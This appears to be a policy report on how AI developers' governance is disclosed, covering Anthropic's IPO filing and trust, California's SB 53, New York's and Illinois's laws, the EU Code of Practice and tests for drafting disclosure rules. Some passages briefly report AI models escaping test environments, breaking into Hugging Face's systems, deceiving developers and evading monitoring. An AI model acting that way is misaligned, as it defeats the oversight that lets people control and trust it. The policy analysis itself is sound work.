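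After Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026, it was again unclear whether other shareholders could override the trust. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous author loops (2026) found nothing in the new charter that let them do so, and inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

The same post showed that the trust's appointees were not a majority of the board, although the trust could elect four of the seven directors. One of its seats had been empty since May, so its appointees made up three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie.

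Outsiders were also relying on leaks about a large upcoming change in voting power. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the founders would get extra votes. In September, Allmind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview* listed the founders' voting terms among the facts missing from every public document. On 22 October, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a *Wall Street Journal* story, still called the trust opaque.

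### What the registration statement added

Four days later Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC. The cover describes five classes of stock. The public buys Class A, with one vote per share. Strategic partners mostly hold Class N, which has the same claim on profits but no vote unless the law requires one. The trust has Class T, the founders have Class F, and other employees have Class E, which carries a vote only on "certain limited matters".

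Class F is a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. It belongs to a company whose members are seven of Anthropic's founders, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. The Class A shares together carry the other 49.9%, no matter how many of them Anthropic issues.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explained that when most of the seven founders cannot agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained for 90 days. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, pointed out that any four of the seven can direct the whole 50.1%.

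The founders' voting power depends little on how much of the company they own. The seven founders each have about 240 million Class A shares, or about 1.7 billion in total. Lichtenberg puts Anthropic's charitable fund at 846.8 million shares, or about 5% of the company, which implies that the founders own about 10%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the general vote through Class F.

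However, the general vote does not decide who controls the board. In *Anthropic After the IPO*, Zinner (2026) concludes from the final prospectus that the general vote elects three of the seven directors and the trust elects the other four. One of those four seats needs an additional approval, so the trust cannot choose its majority entirely on its own.

The table compares what outsiders knew shortly before the filing with what the listing documents added.

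| Question | Early October 2026 | After the filing |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects the seven directors? | The trust four, common shareholders two, preferred shareholders one | The trust four, the general vote three |
| How many votes do the founders have? | Press reports of a plan for extra votes | 50.1% of the general vote, through one share |
| Who appoints the trustees? | The trustees, for one-year terms | The same, with advance notice to a board committee and no limit on terms |
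| Is the trust agreement public? | No | Yes, as an exhibit |
| Who can overrule the trust? | An unspecified share of stockholders | The founders and employees together, as Mowshowitz reads the filing |

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust agreement and the founders' agreement among 33 exhibits. Nineteen days earlier, the post by loops had asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement. People had been asking for it since at least 2024, and Anthropic could have published it at any time.

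The filing largely resolves one of Stein-Perlman's worries. According to Zinner, Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, but both hold Class N shares, which give them almost no say in shareholder votes. They can still press the company in other ways, because they supply it with computing capacity and financing under contract.

The people who could overrule the trust now seem to be insiders. Suppose the directors chosen by the trust want to hold back a new model and the founders want to release it. The founders cannot remove those directors with their 50.1%, because Class F does not vote on the trust's seats. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders would need the employees' support.

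That may be a better check than one run by outside investors, since employees know the models and some of them joined because they worry about safety. But many own shares that a long delay could make less valuable. Anthropic designed the trust so that its members would have no financial stake in the company, yet the people who can overrule them have one. Rijo also notes that employees lose their special voting stock if they join a competitor, so someone who left for a rival laboratory over a safety dispute would lose their vote.

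The trust also has less direct influence over release decisions than its power over the board suggests. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that the filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. They act mainly by choosing directors, and if they thought a model due for release next week was too dangerous, replacing directors would probably not stop it in time. Their only direct say is that Anthropic's safety policy requires their approval when the company's case rests heavily on marginal risk, and Anthropic can rewrite that policy.

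Anthropic writes in the filing that it intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Lichtenberg names the four in office in October: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds support that view, though they can learn about AI safety or hire people who know it.

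Anthropic's later amendments barely changed this structure. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, moved the creation of the employees' stock from the completion of the share sale to just before it. The sale closed three days later.

### What the listing left out

Companies may black out parts of their exhibits that they treat as confidential and that are not material to investors. Rijo found that Anthropic had used this exception heavily in its commercial agreements. Google can make up to $30 billion of funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, but the revenue targets are blacked out. If Anthropic were slightly short of a target, it would have another reason to release a profitable model quickly. Readers can see that this pressure might arise, but they cannot tell when.

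Other gaps arise because Regulation S-K, the SEC's standard list of questions, does not cover them. It has no item on how often an AI developer's chief executive has overruled safety staff or whether its trustees have ever objected to a release. The filing describes in detail who holds power at Anthropic, but a company can answer all of the SEC's questions without showing how those people have used that power in safety decisions.

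The SEC hasn't confirmed that the answers are true either. The cover of the registration statement carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Investors have to rely mainly on the threat of lawsuits or prosecution to deter Anthropic from making false statements.

Critics have complained more about the tone. Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic warns in the filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Mowshowitz found that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and treats the problem of making AI systems do what people intend as fairly ordinary. He thinks Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal business, and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

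Anthropic had to explain its strategy to investors in the prospectus, and that strategy is also among the things the public most needs to know about. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic describes a business plan built around AI that improves AI, and expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) focused on a different weakness, the "wiggle room" the filing leaves Anthropic on its public mission. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's benefit. The law does not specify how much weight each should get. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so someone harmed by a model could not use it against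 the company.

The company also publishes a yearly report on how well it serves that mission. Anthropic (2026) accepts in the foreword to its 2026 Public Benefit Report that readers should not take its progress "on faith". The report includes a commentary by the trust, which is more than most companies offer. But Anthropic chose the report's five goals and assesses its own progress towards them.

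### Which developers have to file

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon file with the SEC because their shares are listed, and Anthropic now does too. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, published a prospectus in 2026.

OpenAI was still preparing its listing in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted in June that OpenAI would probably have made its registration statement public by the time Anthropic set its share price. Companies can submit a draft confidentially, and the public learns nothing from it until it is released. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, is privately owned and does not file with the SEC.

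Securities law therefore covers these companies according to how they raise money, not how dangerous their models are. Anthropic's trust had been in place for about three years before the agreement behind it became public, which happened only when Anthropic decided to sell shares. If the company had stayed private, the agreement might still be secret.

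## What the law already requires

Securities law applies to an AI developer only when it sells shares to the public. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety information regardless of how they raise money. New York and Illinois have copied most of its law, and the European Union has a more detailed code. These rules concern danger to the public, so a developer cannot leave something out because investors would not care about it. But they mostly require a developer to describe its governance, and rarely require it to show that it followed its own policies or that those policies work.

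### Who SB 53 covers

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful AI models, and convened a group of experts to propose a policy instead. SB 53, a narrower law enacted in September 2025, follows their report. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) sets two thresholds. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later training counts toward the total, so a company that takes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and adds 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning crosses the threshold. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

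Most of the governance duties apply only to large frontier developers, and revenue is an odd way to pick them. A company that earns $400 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 does not count as large until 2028. A laboratory that raised $10 billion from investors and sold nothing could train models as dangerous as anyone's and use them internally, but it would not count as large unless it had a high-revenue affiliate. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions.

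The duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. The law would not cover a chatbot that gave bad medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time.

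### The published framework

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", the law's name for a safety framework. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

1. using national, international and industry standards
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them
3. applying safeguards based on the results
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
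5. using outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
8. spotting critical safety incidents and dealing with them
9. setting up "internal governance practices" to make sure the company carries out the rest
10. judging and limiting the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

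The ninth item is all that SB 53 requires about governance in general. A developer does not have to name the person who approves releases, explain what the board can reverse, or describe how staff can object. It could probably comply with a paragraph about a committee of senior staff that meets regularly. The fourth item covers how the developer approaches release decisions, but not how any particular decision went.

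All ten items therefore call for a description, but the developer must also comply with what it describes, and the attorney general can sue if it does not. This makes SB 53 stronger than the promises companies made at the White House and in Seoul, which nobody could enforce. However, the developer doesn't have to publish a record of its compliance with the framework as a whole, so the attorney general would have to learn of most breaches some other way, such as from an employee.

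Making the framework binding also gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose one company writes that its safety team must approve every release, and another writes that its leaders may consider the safety team's advice. If both release a model over the team's objection, only the first has broken the law. Phrases like "may consider" were common in frameworks before SB 53 took effect, and the law does nothing to discourage them.

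The rule on changes to the framework is better. A developer must review its framework at least once a year, and within 30 days of any material change it must publish the new text and a justification. A company that drops a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to pause, must now publish its reasons if the promise was in the framework it publishes under the law. The company may still make the change, but outsiders get a dated record of it.

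### Reports on models and on internal use

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller frontier developers need only state the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took to fulfil the framework for that model.

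That last summary is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring a published record of compliance. The test results provide some evidence about the model, and perhaps about its safeguards. But neither the summary nor the test results show whether the company's decision process works. If a chief executive released a model against the safety staff's advice, the report would have to summarise the tests but could leave out the advice.

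The duty also starts only when a developer makes the model available to a third party, and giving a model to an outside evaluator does not count. A model that a company uses only internally never needs a transparency report. Instead, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use every three months. The developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it notifies the office in writing.

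The word "any" leaves a gap, because a company that carried out no assessment during the quarter seems to have nothing to summarise. The company must describe in its framework how it assesses internal use, and it must follow that description, but it decides how often the framework requires an assessment. Matthews and Postlewaite's warning about rules that require companies to publish whatever tests they run also applies here, although a confidential filing does a company less harm than a public one.

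The law does not list what a developer's summary must contain, so the office could receive a description, a record or evidence that safeguards work. One company might report that its monitoring caught 38 of 40 planted attempts to evade it, and another might report that it judged the risk to be low.

### Incidents in California

A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

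SB 53 defines critical safety incidents so narrowly that many serious failures would not count. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would have no duty under this rule to tell the state until somebody was hurt.

The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the harm alone would not have triggered a report. OpenAI would have had to conclude that its models had deceived it and that the deception met the other conditions.

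An incident report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short statement of what happened and whether internal use was involved. It doesn't have to include the cause, the safeguard that failed or whether anyone had warned of the problem. The state therefore learns that something went wrong but little about the governance behind it. From January 2027 the office must summarise the incidents for the legislature each year, with the companies' names removed.

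### New York and Illinois

When Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state's Senate and 110 to 0 in its House, so disclosure by AI developers has support from both parties there.

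Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one template. They use the same thresholds, ten subjects and definition of a critical safety incident, including its gap for stolen weights. OpenAI supports the shared template. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the company sees the state laws as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism".

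The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework that "describes in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California requires only that it "describes" the developer's approach. The added words could matter a lot. New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the law. That office can write rules to implement it and may consider requiring developers to report or publish more information if this would help safety and transparency. The office could probably use this power to define "in detail", or to require specific facts about governance, without a new statute.

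The RAISE Act also requires every large developer to file a statement of who owns it. A privately held company must name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, but a publicly traded company only has to name owners of 50% or more. The 5% rule is a start for companies like OpenAI that had not gone public, but it would be a poor guide to who controls them. Based on figures in Anthropic's share sale documents, each of its seven founders owns about 1.4% of the company. A list of 5% owners could have left out all seven, although together they control just over half of the general vote.

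Illinois copied the ownership statement and added a yearly independent audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify the audit as the main way the law goes beyond those of the other two states. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has empowered the senior staff responsible for them. This is the closest any of the three laws comes to requiring evidence that governance works. But neither the audits nor the state's own framework duty starts until 2028. Illinois also requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make companies easier to compare.

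Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report an incident, much less time than California does. In Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot gain time by delaying its own determination, as it can under the SEC's cybersecurity rule. New York uses the same test but also allows the 72 hours to run from the company's determination that an incident has occurred. It does not specify which applies if the determination comes late, and a developer that had waited would surely argue for the later date.

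### The European Code

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale danger from the most capable models. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies can comply by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission, or show compliance in another way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, for instance by requesting information or access to a model.

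The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers governance in much more detail than the American state laws do. A company that signs the Code must explain in its framework who is responsible for overseeing risk, managing it, monitoring how well it is managed, and assuring the board that the process is adequate.

The Code also describes an arrangement that it presumes to be adequate. A board committee or independent body oversees risk, and the executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them and must not run the activities that create the risk. An internal audit function reports to the board. Most of the frameworks that companies had published by late 2025 described no such risk officer, so this part of the Code addresses a weakness. It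 also sets a standard for how a company should organise itself, whereas SB 53 only requires the company to describe whatever arrangement it has.

The Code also requires a compliance record. After releasing a model, the company must assess at least once a year whether its framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it, and must do so sooner if there is reason to think the framework is failing. The assessment must include every departure from the framework and the reasons for it. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement. The Code's clause on notifying the EU's AI Office covers the framework and its updates but not this assessment, so the office may have to request it.

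The Code lists signs of a healthy risk culture, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people use and managers act on. These would be good evidence that a company's governance works, but the Code gives them only as examples and doesn't require companies to measure them.

Companies must give the AI Office a copy of their framework and, by the time each model goes on the market, a detailed report on it. They may redact these documents only where national security law requires it. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that a reader can check the company's interpretation. The public gets much less, since the Code requires companies to publish summaries only "as necessary".

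The Code's deadlines for reporting an incident depend on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, fundamental rights or the environment. Stolen model weights count as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face would seem to count too, if the Code covers models still being tested. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, the company must send a final report that analyzes the root cause and any safeguards that failed.

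| Governance item | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for safety | Description of governance practices | Detailed description | Description, plus an auditor's view of whether senior staff have real power | Description of each role, measured against a model structure |
| Whether the company followed its framework | Summary of steps taken for each released model | Same | Same, plus a yearly audit | Yearly assessment, with every departure and the reasons |
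| Changes to the framework | Published with a justification within 30 days | Same | Same | Sent to the AI Office within five business days, with a log of changes |
| Risks of internal use | Confidential summary every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule | Same as New York | Part of the framework, with no quarterly summary |
| Ownership of the developer | Not required | 5% owners, or 50% owners if listed | Same | Not required |
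| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| How often leaders overruled safety staff | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

### What the first year produced

A developer can describe its approach to internal use without revealing much. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, covers internal use only "in some cases". SB 53 requires OpenAI to describe how it approaches the risks of internal use, and "in some cases" is arguably part of such a description. But an outsider can't tell how often OpenAI leaves internal use out, and nobody could easily show that OpenAI had broken the framework by leaving out a particular model. New York's office could test its new wording on this phrase, since a detailed description ought to specify which cases.

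The same framework commits OpenAI to justify in writing its decision to accept a risk. This promise is more useful because it creates a record that an inspector could later ask to see. SB 53 makes the promise binding if this framework counts as OpenAI's framework under the law, but it does not entitle the public to read the justification.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, defends SB 53 as a way out of what it calls an evidence dilemma. Governments that regulate AI too early may lock in bad rules, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence, which lawmakers can then use to write better rules.

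They don't consider the law sufficient. In their view, California still needs more capacity to evaluate models, has to make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents, and has to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also think the state has yet to decide how detailed a framework should be. That is a significant gap, because almost everything SB 53 reveals about governance depends on how detailed the frameworks are.

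Scott Singer, the assessment's lead writer, also worked on the 2025 report that SB 53 follows. Three other contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the advisers, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports. All three finished their work on the assessment before they moved, and few people who know this subject have never worked for a developer or a government. Still, an assessment by people with no part in the law would carry more weight.

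### Whether disclosure is enough

In *Regulating the Frontier*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Bailey (2026) also prefers mandated transparency to prescriptive rules. The EU's experience provides some support for this view. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. But on the day of publication, they warned in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations could cover hundreds of models within a few years. If lawmakers cannot set a lasting compute threshold, they may also be unable to set a lasting threshold for acceptable risk.

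California's government now wants to go further. On 18 November 2026, it released recommendations from its Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. According to the summary in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline safety standards instead of leaving this to the companies. Developers would need independent testing throughout training, development and release. The state could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency, and could cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. Most of these proposals would need new legislation.

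The governor's office cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. That is a reason to doubt that publishing a framework prevents such incidents, but SB 53 had been in force for less than a year, and nobody knows how many incidents would have occurred without it.

The case for standards holds even without those incidents. A developer could truthfully publish that its chief executive decides alone, that nobody can object and that it tests for very little. It would still comply with SB 53 as long as it covered all ten subjects and followed its own minimal rules. Disclosure would change its behaviour only if someone who read the framework could penalise the company for it. Customers might be able to do that, but many of the potential victims could not.

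But the state would struggle to write good standards with the information it now receives. For example, knowing how often companies overrule their safety teams, and what happened afterwards, would help it decide how much power those teams should have, but no existing law requires companies to report this. An emergency shutdown power would also depend on fast reporting. Under SB 53, the state may not learn of an incident for 15 days unless lives are in immediate danger, and it may never learn of stolen weights. So even people who think disclosure alone is too weak have reason to want more of it.

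### The bills before Congress

No federal statute yet imposes similar duties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three main proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block a dangerous model but would not itself set binding safety standards for developers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. They would then presumably have to show the regulator their evidence in advance, whereas SB 53 lets them publish a summary on the day of release. The regulator could also refuse to approve a model until the developer answered its questions, which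 would give it more power to get information than any reporting deadline does.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Of the three, it would probably reveal the most about internal governance, because evaluators on site can see objections that never appear in a published report. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and the evaluators' findings might not become public.

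None of the three would override stronger state laws. SB 53 lets California accept a federal incident report in place of a state one if the federal requirements are at least as strict, and New York and Illinois have similar clauses. Illinois would also require that the federal rule include independent audits. A weaker federal reporting rule would therefore add to developers' paperwork without replacing the state reports.

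## Choosing the facts to require

Current laws mostly require developers to describe their governance, and a legislator who wants more can choose from many other facts. Requiring all of them would produce the padding that Grossman complained of in securities filings, but if the law required only what companies find easiest to report, they would produce more descriptions of committees. Five tests can help a drafter decide which facts to require and how to reword questions that companies could easily dodge.

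### Five tests

The tests work only on specific questions. "Describe how you govern releases" is too broad, but "How many models did you release this year after a member of the safety staff objected in writing?" is narrow enough, because the answer is a number that somebody could look up.

The quickest way to test a proposed disclosure question is to ask whether the answer would change a reader's decision. Suppose a regulator is choosing which developers to inspect, and catching a serious fault is worth five times what an inspection costs. Inspecting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 20%. The regulator initially puts a company's chance at 10%. Learning that the company has a safety committee might lower that to 9%, and the regulator still wouldn't inspect. Learning that it released two models over written objections might raise it to 30%, and the regulator would inspect.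 If no plausible answer would lead anyone to act differently, the rule should leave the question out.

Some figures that companies already publish do poorly on this test. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both report measures of how far AI has taken over their research, but that neither has proposed a level at which those measures would trigger limits.

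The drafter should then ask whether the company made a record at the time. Unlike a summary the legal department writes a year later, an email from the day before a release shows what staff thought before they knew how the release would turn out. Where no record exists, the rule can require one, which takes the least effort when the record comes out of work the company already does. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes surveying researchers about how far AI shaped each major decision, and suggests building the survey into existing approval steps such as the sign-off for a training run. A question about objections could go on the same form.

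Two competent checkers with the same records should also reach the same answer. A drafter can test this before the rule takes effect by giving two checkers the files on 50 past releases and asking which ones went ahead over an objection. Suppose both mark the same 6, each marks another 4 that the other doesn't, and neither marks the remaining 36. They agree on 42 of the 50, or 84%, but that includes the 36 that neither marked. Of the 14 that at least one checker marked, they agree on only 6, so the definition of "objection" needs more work.

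Terms that a company defines itself often fail this test. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal its chief executive had set the year before. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) noted that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result. The definition refers to "well-defined research tasks", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two outsiders could easily disagree about which tasks qualify.

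The risk of faking an answer depends partly on how many people know the truth. If each of them has a 5% chance of exposing a lie within a year, independently of the others, the chance of exposure is 5% when one person knows, about 40% when ten know, and about 79% when thirty know. Real colleagues influence each other and may all stay quiet for the same reason, so the larger figures are probably too high. Still, a company would find it much harder to lie about who approved a release, which dozens of people saw, than about what the chief executive privately thought of it.

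The remaining test is whether requiring a company to disclose the fact would make it behave worse. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies to AI developers the warning that a duty to disclose test results can discourage testing. Charnock and colleagues report a similar worry that a company required to publish unfavourable findings about its own governance practices may stop examining those practices closely.

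A drafter should drop a fact that nobody would act on. If a fact fails one of the other tests, the drafter can reword the question, add a duty to keep records, or ask for a related fact that is harder to distort. If none of that works, the fact doesn't belong in a rule, however important it is.

### Four kinds of fact

How well a fact does on these tests depends largely on whether it is a document, an event, a quantity or a judgement.

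Documents include the company's charter, the terms of a trust such as Anthropic's, and any text that gives someone the power to veto a release. They are the most credible kind of disclosure because they exist before a regulator asks for them, and because lawyers, directors and sometimes the state hold copies, so a forgery could easily be discovered. A rule should require the full text with every amendment, since a summary can leave out an important clause.

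However, a document only establishes who is allowed to do something. Chan and Padarath make this point about permission lists, which set out what AI systems inside a company may do without human approval. Managers might grant exceptions freely, or the person who has to approve an action might do so without reviewing it.

Events show whether the documents constrain the company. These events include exceptions to the safety framework, releases over a recorded objection, and cases where staff began using a model before testing was finished. If somebody recorded an event at the time, the evidence of it can be almost as good as a document, but a company can avoid making the record.

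The order of testing and internal deployment shows how carefully a requirement must be worded. The evaluator METR argued in a January 2025 post, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, that developers should at least test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test Claude Mythos Preview's alignment, roughly whether it behaves as intended, before deploying it widely inside the company. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that the model was available internally for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it.

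If a rule required companies to say whether they tested a model before deploying it internally, a company could truthfully answer yes after letting fifty engineers use the model for a month, running one test and then giving everyone access. It would be better to require the dates when someone outside the training team first used the model, when the tests for dangerous capabilities began and ended, and when general use began.

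Quantities look more objective than they are. Suppose a developer has 60 people doing safety research, 90 building safeguards into products and 350 moderating content. It could truthfully report 60, 150 or 500 safety staff. Chan and Padarath, who consider AI researchers in general, address this by excluding product, marketing and legal staff and counting each team separately. They also warn that headcount is ambiguous, because a company may need fewer researchers once AI does more of the work. A shrinking safety team could therefore mean less effort or more automation, and either might leave fewer people able to catch mistakes.

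Even a figure that nobody disputes can mean different things to different readers. Anthropic disclosed that its staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview. It estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research disputes that estimate in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It guesses that an uplift of about five times would be enough if the figure means something like how much faster each person works. A reported uplift of four is either far below a worrying level or close to it, depending on what "productive" means. Redwood Research has also guessed that engineers would probably be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, since AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

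Whether a company has a good safety culture and whether its leaders take danger seriously are matters of judgement. These may matter more than anything else a company could disclose, but a company can hardly prove them. A careless developer can describe its values in the same words as a careful one, so readers can't use those statements to tell them apart. A rule can instead require companies to disclose events that serious leadership would make more likely, such as releases they delayed on safety advice, and leave the judgement to readers.

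### The tests applied

The table takes one fact of each kind through the five tests.

| Test | Document: who can veto a release | Event: releases made over a recorded objection | Quantity: share of computing power spent on safety | Judgement: whether leaders take safety seriously |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would it change a decision? | Yes. A regulator would watch a company more closely if one person decides alone | Yes. A single case would justify asking for the file | Perhaps. A sharp fall would raise questions, but one year's figure means little | Only if readers had a reason to believe it |
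| Did the company make a record at the time? | Yes, in the charter, framework or delegation of powers | Only if staff object in writing and the company keeps the objections | Partly. Logs show which jobs ran, but not always what they were for | No |
| Would two checkers agree? | Usually, though overlapping powers can cause disputes | Yes, once the rule defines an objection | Only if the rule fixes what counts as safety and what the total includes | No |
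| What would faking it cost? | A lot. The company would have to forge a text that many people have seen | A fair amount. The sender and the recipients would remember a deleted message | Little. Someone could relabel jobs | Almost nothing |
| Would requiring it distort behaviour? | Not much | Yes. Managers may discourage staff from writing objections down | Yes. The company may relabel work or run pointless safety jobs | Yes. Leaders may spend time on looking serious |
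| Result | Require it | Require it, and require the company to log objections | Require it only with fixed definitions | Leave it out and ask for related events |

Even when a question passes the tests, a company can give an accurate answer that misleads. A company asked who can veto a release might name its head of safety but leave out that the chief executive can lift the veto after two days, or that the veto doesn't apply to a launch to 10,000 customers because the company calls it a "preview". The rule should therefore also require companies to disclose who can overturn the veto or dismiss the person who holds it, and should define a release by how many outsiders get access.

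If companies have to disclose only the releases they made over a recorded objection, a company could report none because its managers persuaded every objector to withdraw before the final meeting. Some withdrawals would be sincere, since people change their minds when they see better evidence. The rule should therefore require companies to report all written objections, sorted by whether managers accepted them, staff withdrew them or managers overruled them. A company with thirty withdrawals and no overruled objections would then need to explain why staff withdrew so many.

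The share of computing power spent on safety is much easier to manipulate. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units: 500 to serve customers, 400 to train models, 60 for experiments to make models more capable and 40 for safety research. The company could truthfully report that safety research gets 4% of the total, 8% if it leaves out serving customers, or 40% if it counts only experiments and safety research. If it also counts as safety research 50 training units that taught a model to refuse dangerous requests, the last figure rises to 60%. A rule would have to specify what the total includes, list the activities that count as safety and forbid a company from changing its method without recalculating the figures for earlier years.

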